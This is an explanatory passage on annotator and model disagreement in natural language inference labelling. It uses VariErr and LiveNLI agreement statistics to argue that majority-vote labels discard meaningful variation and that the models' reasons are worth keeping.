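### What a single label leaves out

In natural language inference, the task on which Kohli's nine models voted, a single label can hide the reasoning behind it. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses the sentences "The woman is preparing dinner in the kitchen" and "The woman is making dessert". One annotator chose "neutral" because the first sentence doesn't rule out dessert. Another chose "contradiction" because dessert is a different kind of food from dinner. Both had noticed that the first sentence doesn't mention dessert, but they drew different conclusions from that.

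Such conflicts are common in the two datasets the researchers analysed. In VariErr, the same four annotators labelled every item. LiveNLI has at least ten annotators per item, so they compared the four who had labelled the most items in common.

| Split among four annotators | VariErr | LiveNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All agree | 43.75% | 21.74% |
| Three against one | 28.95% | 34.78% |
| Two against two | 23.36% | 23.48% |
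| Two, one and one | 3.95% | 20.00% |

We can use these shares to calculate how well any single label could represent the annotators. The most popular label matches all four annotators in the first row, three in the second and two in the others. Even a system that always chose that label would match a randomly chosen annotator only 79% of the time on VariErr and 70% on LiveNLI.

Discarding minority labels can distort estimates of how common something is. Suppose 60% of qualified coders would call each of 100 tutoring replies a hint. The average coder would count 60 hints, but a majority vote on each reply would count 100. A debate that always ended with the majority's label would produce the same overcount.

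When annotators disagree, researchers can keep the share who chose each label. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. It uses the probability a model gives each label in the statistical analysis, instead of only the model's top choice.

Votes from several models are not a reliable substitute for the spread of human opinion. In *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026) found that groups of models can produce label distributions similar to people's, but also have their own patterns of disagreement. If four of six models choose "neutral", we can't assume that two-thirds of people would.

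Some minority labels are mistakes and should not be kept. In VariErr, annotators explained their labels and then judged whether the explanations were valid. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) uses language models to generate and check such explanations, to try to separate errors from reasonable differences.

A single label is appropriate when a written rule settles the question, as in the etiquette stories, or when someone has to act on the answer, as in deciding whether to read a paper. When the codebook is unclear or the text supports two readings, the models' first labels and reasons are worth saving even if the models later agree. An expert needs to know what the models disagreed about to decide whether to correct a mistake, add a rule or keep both labels.
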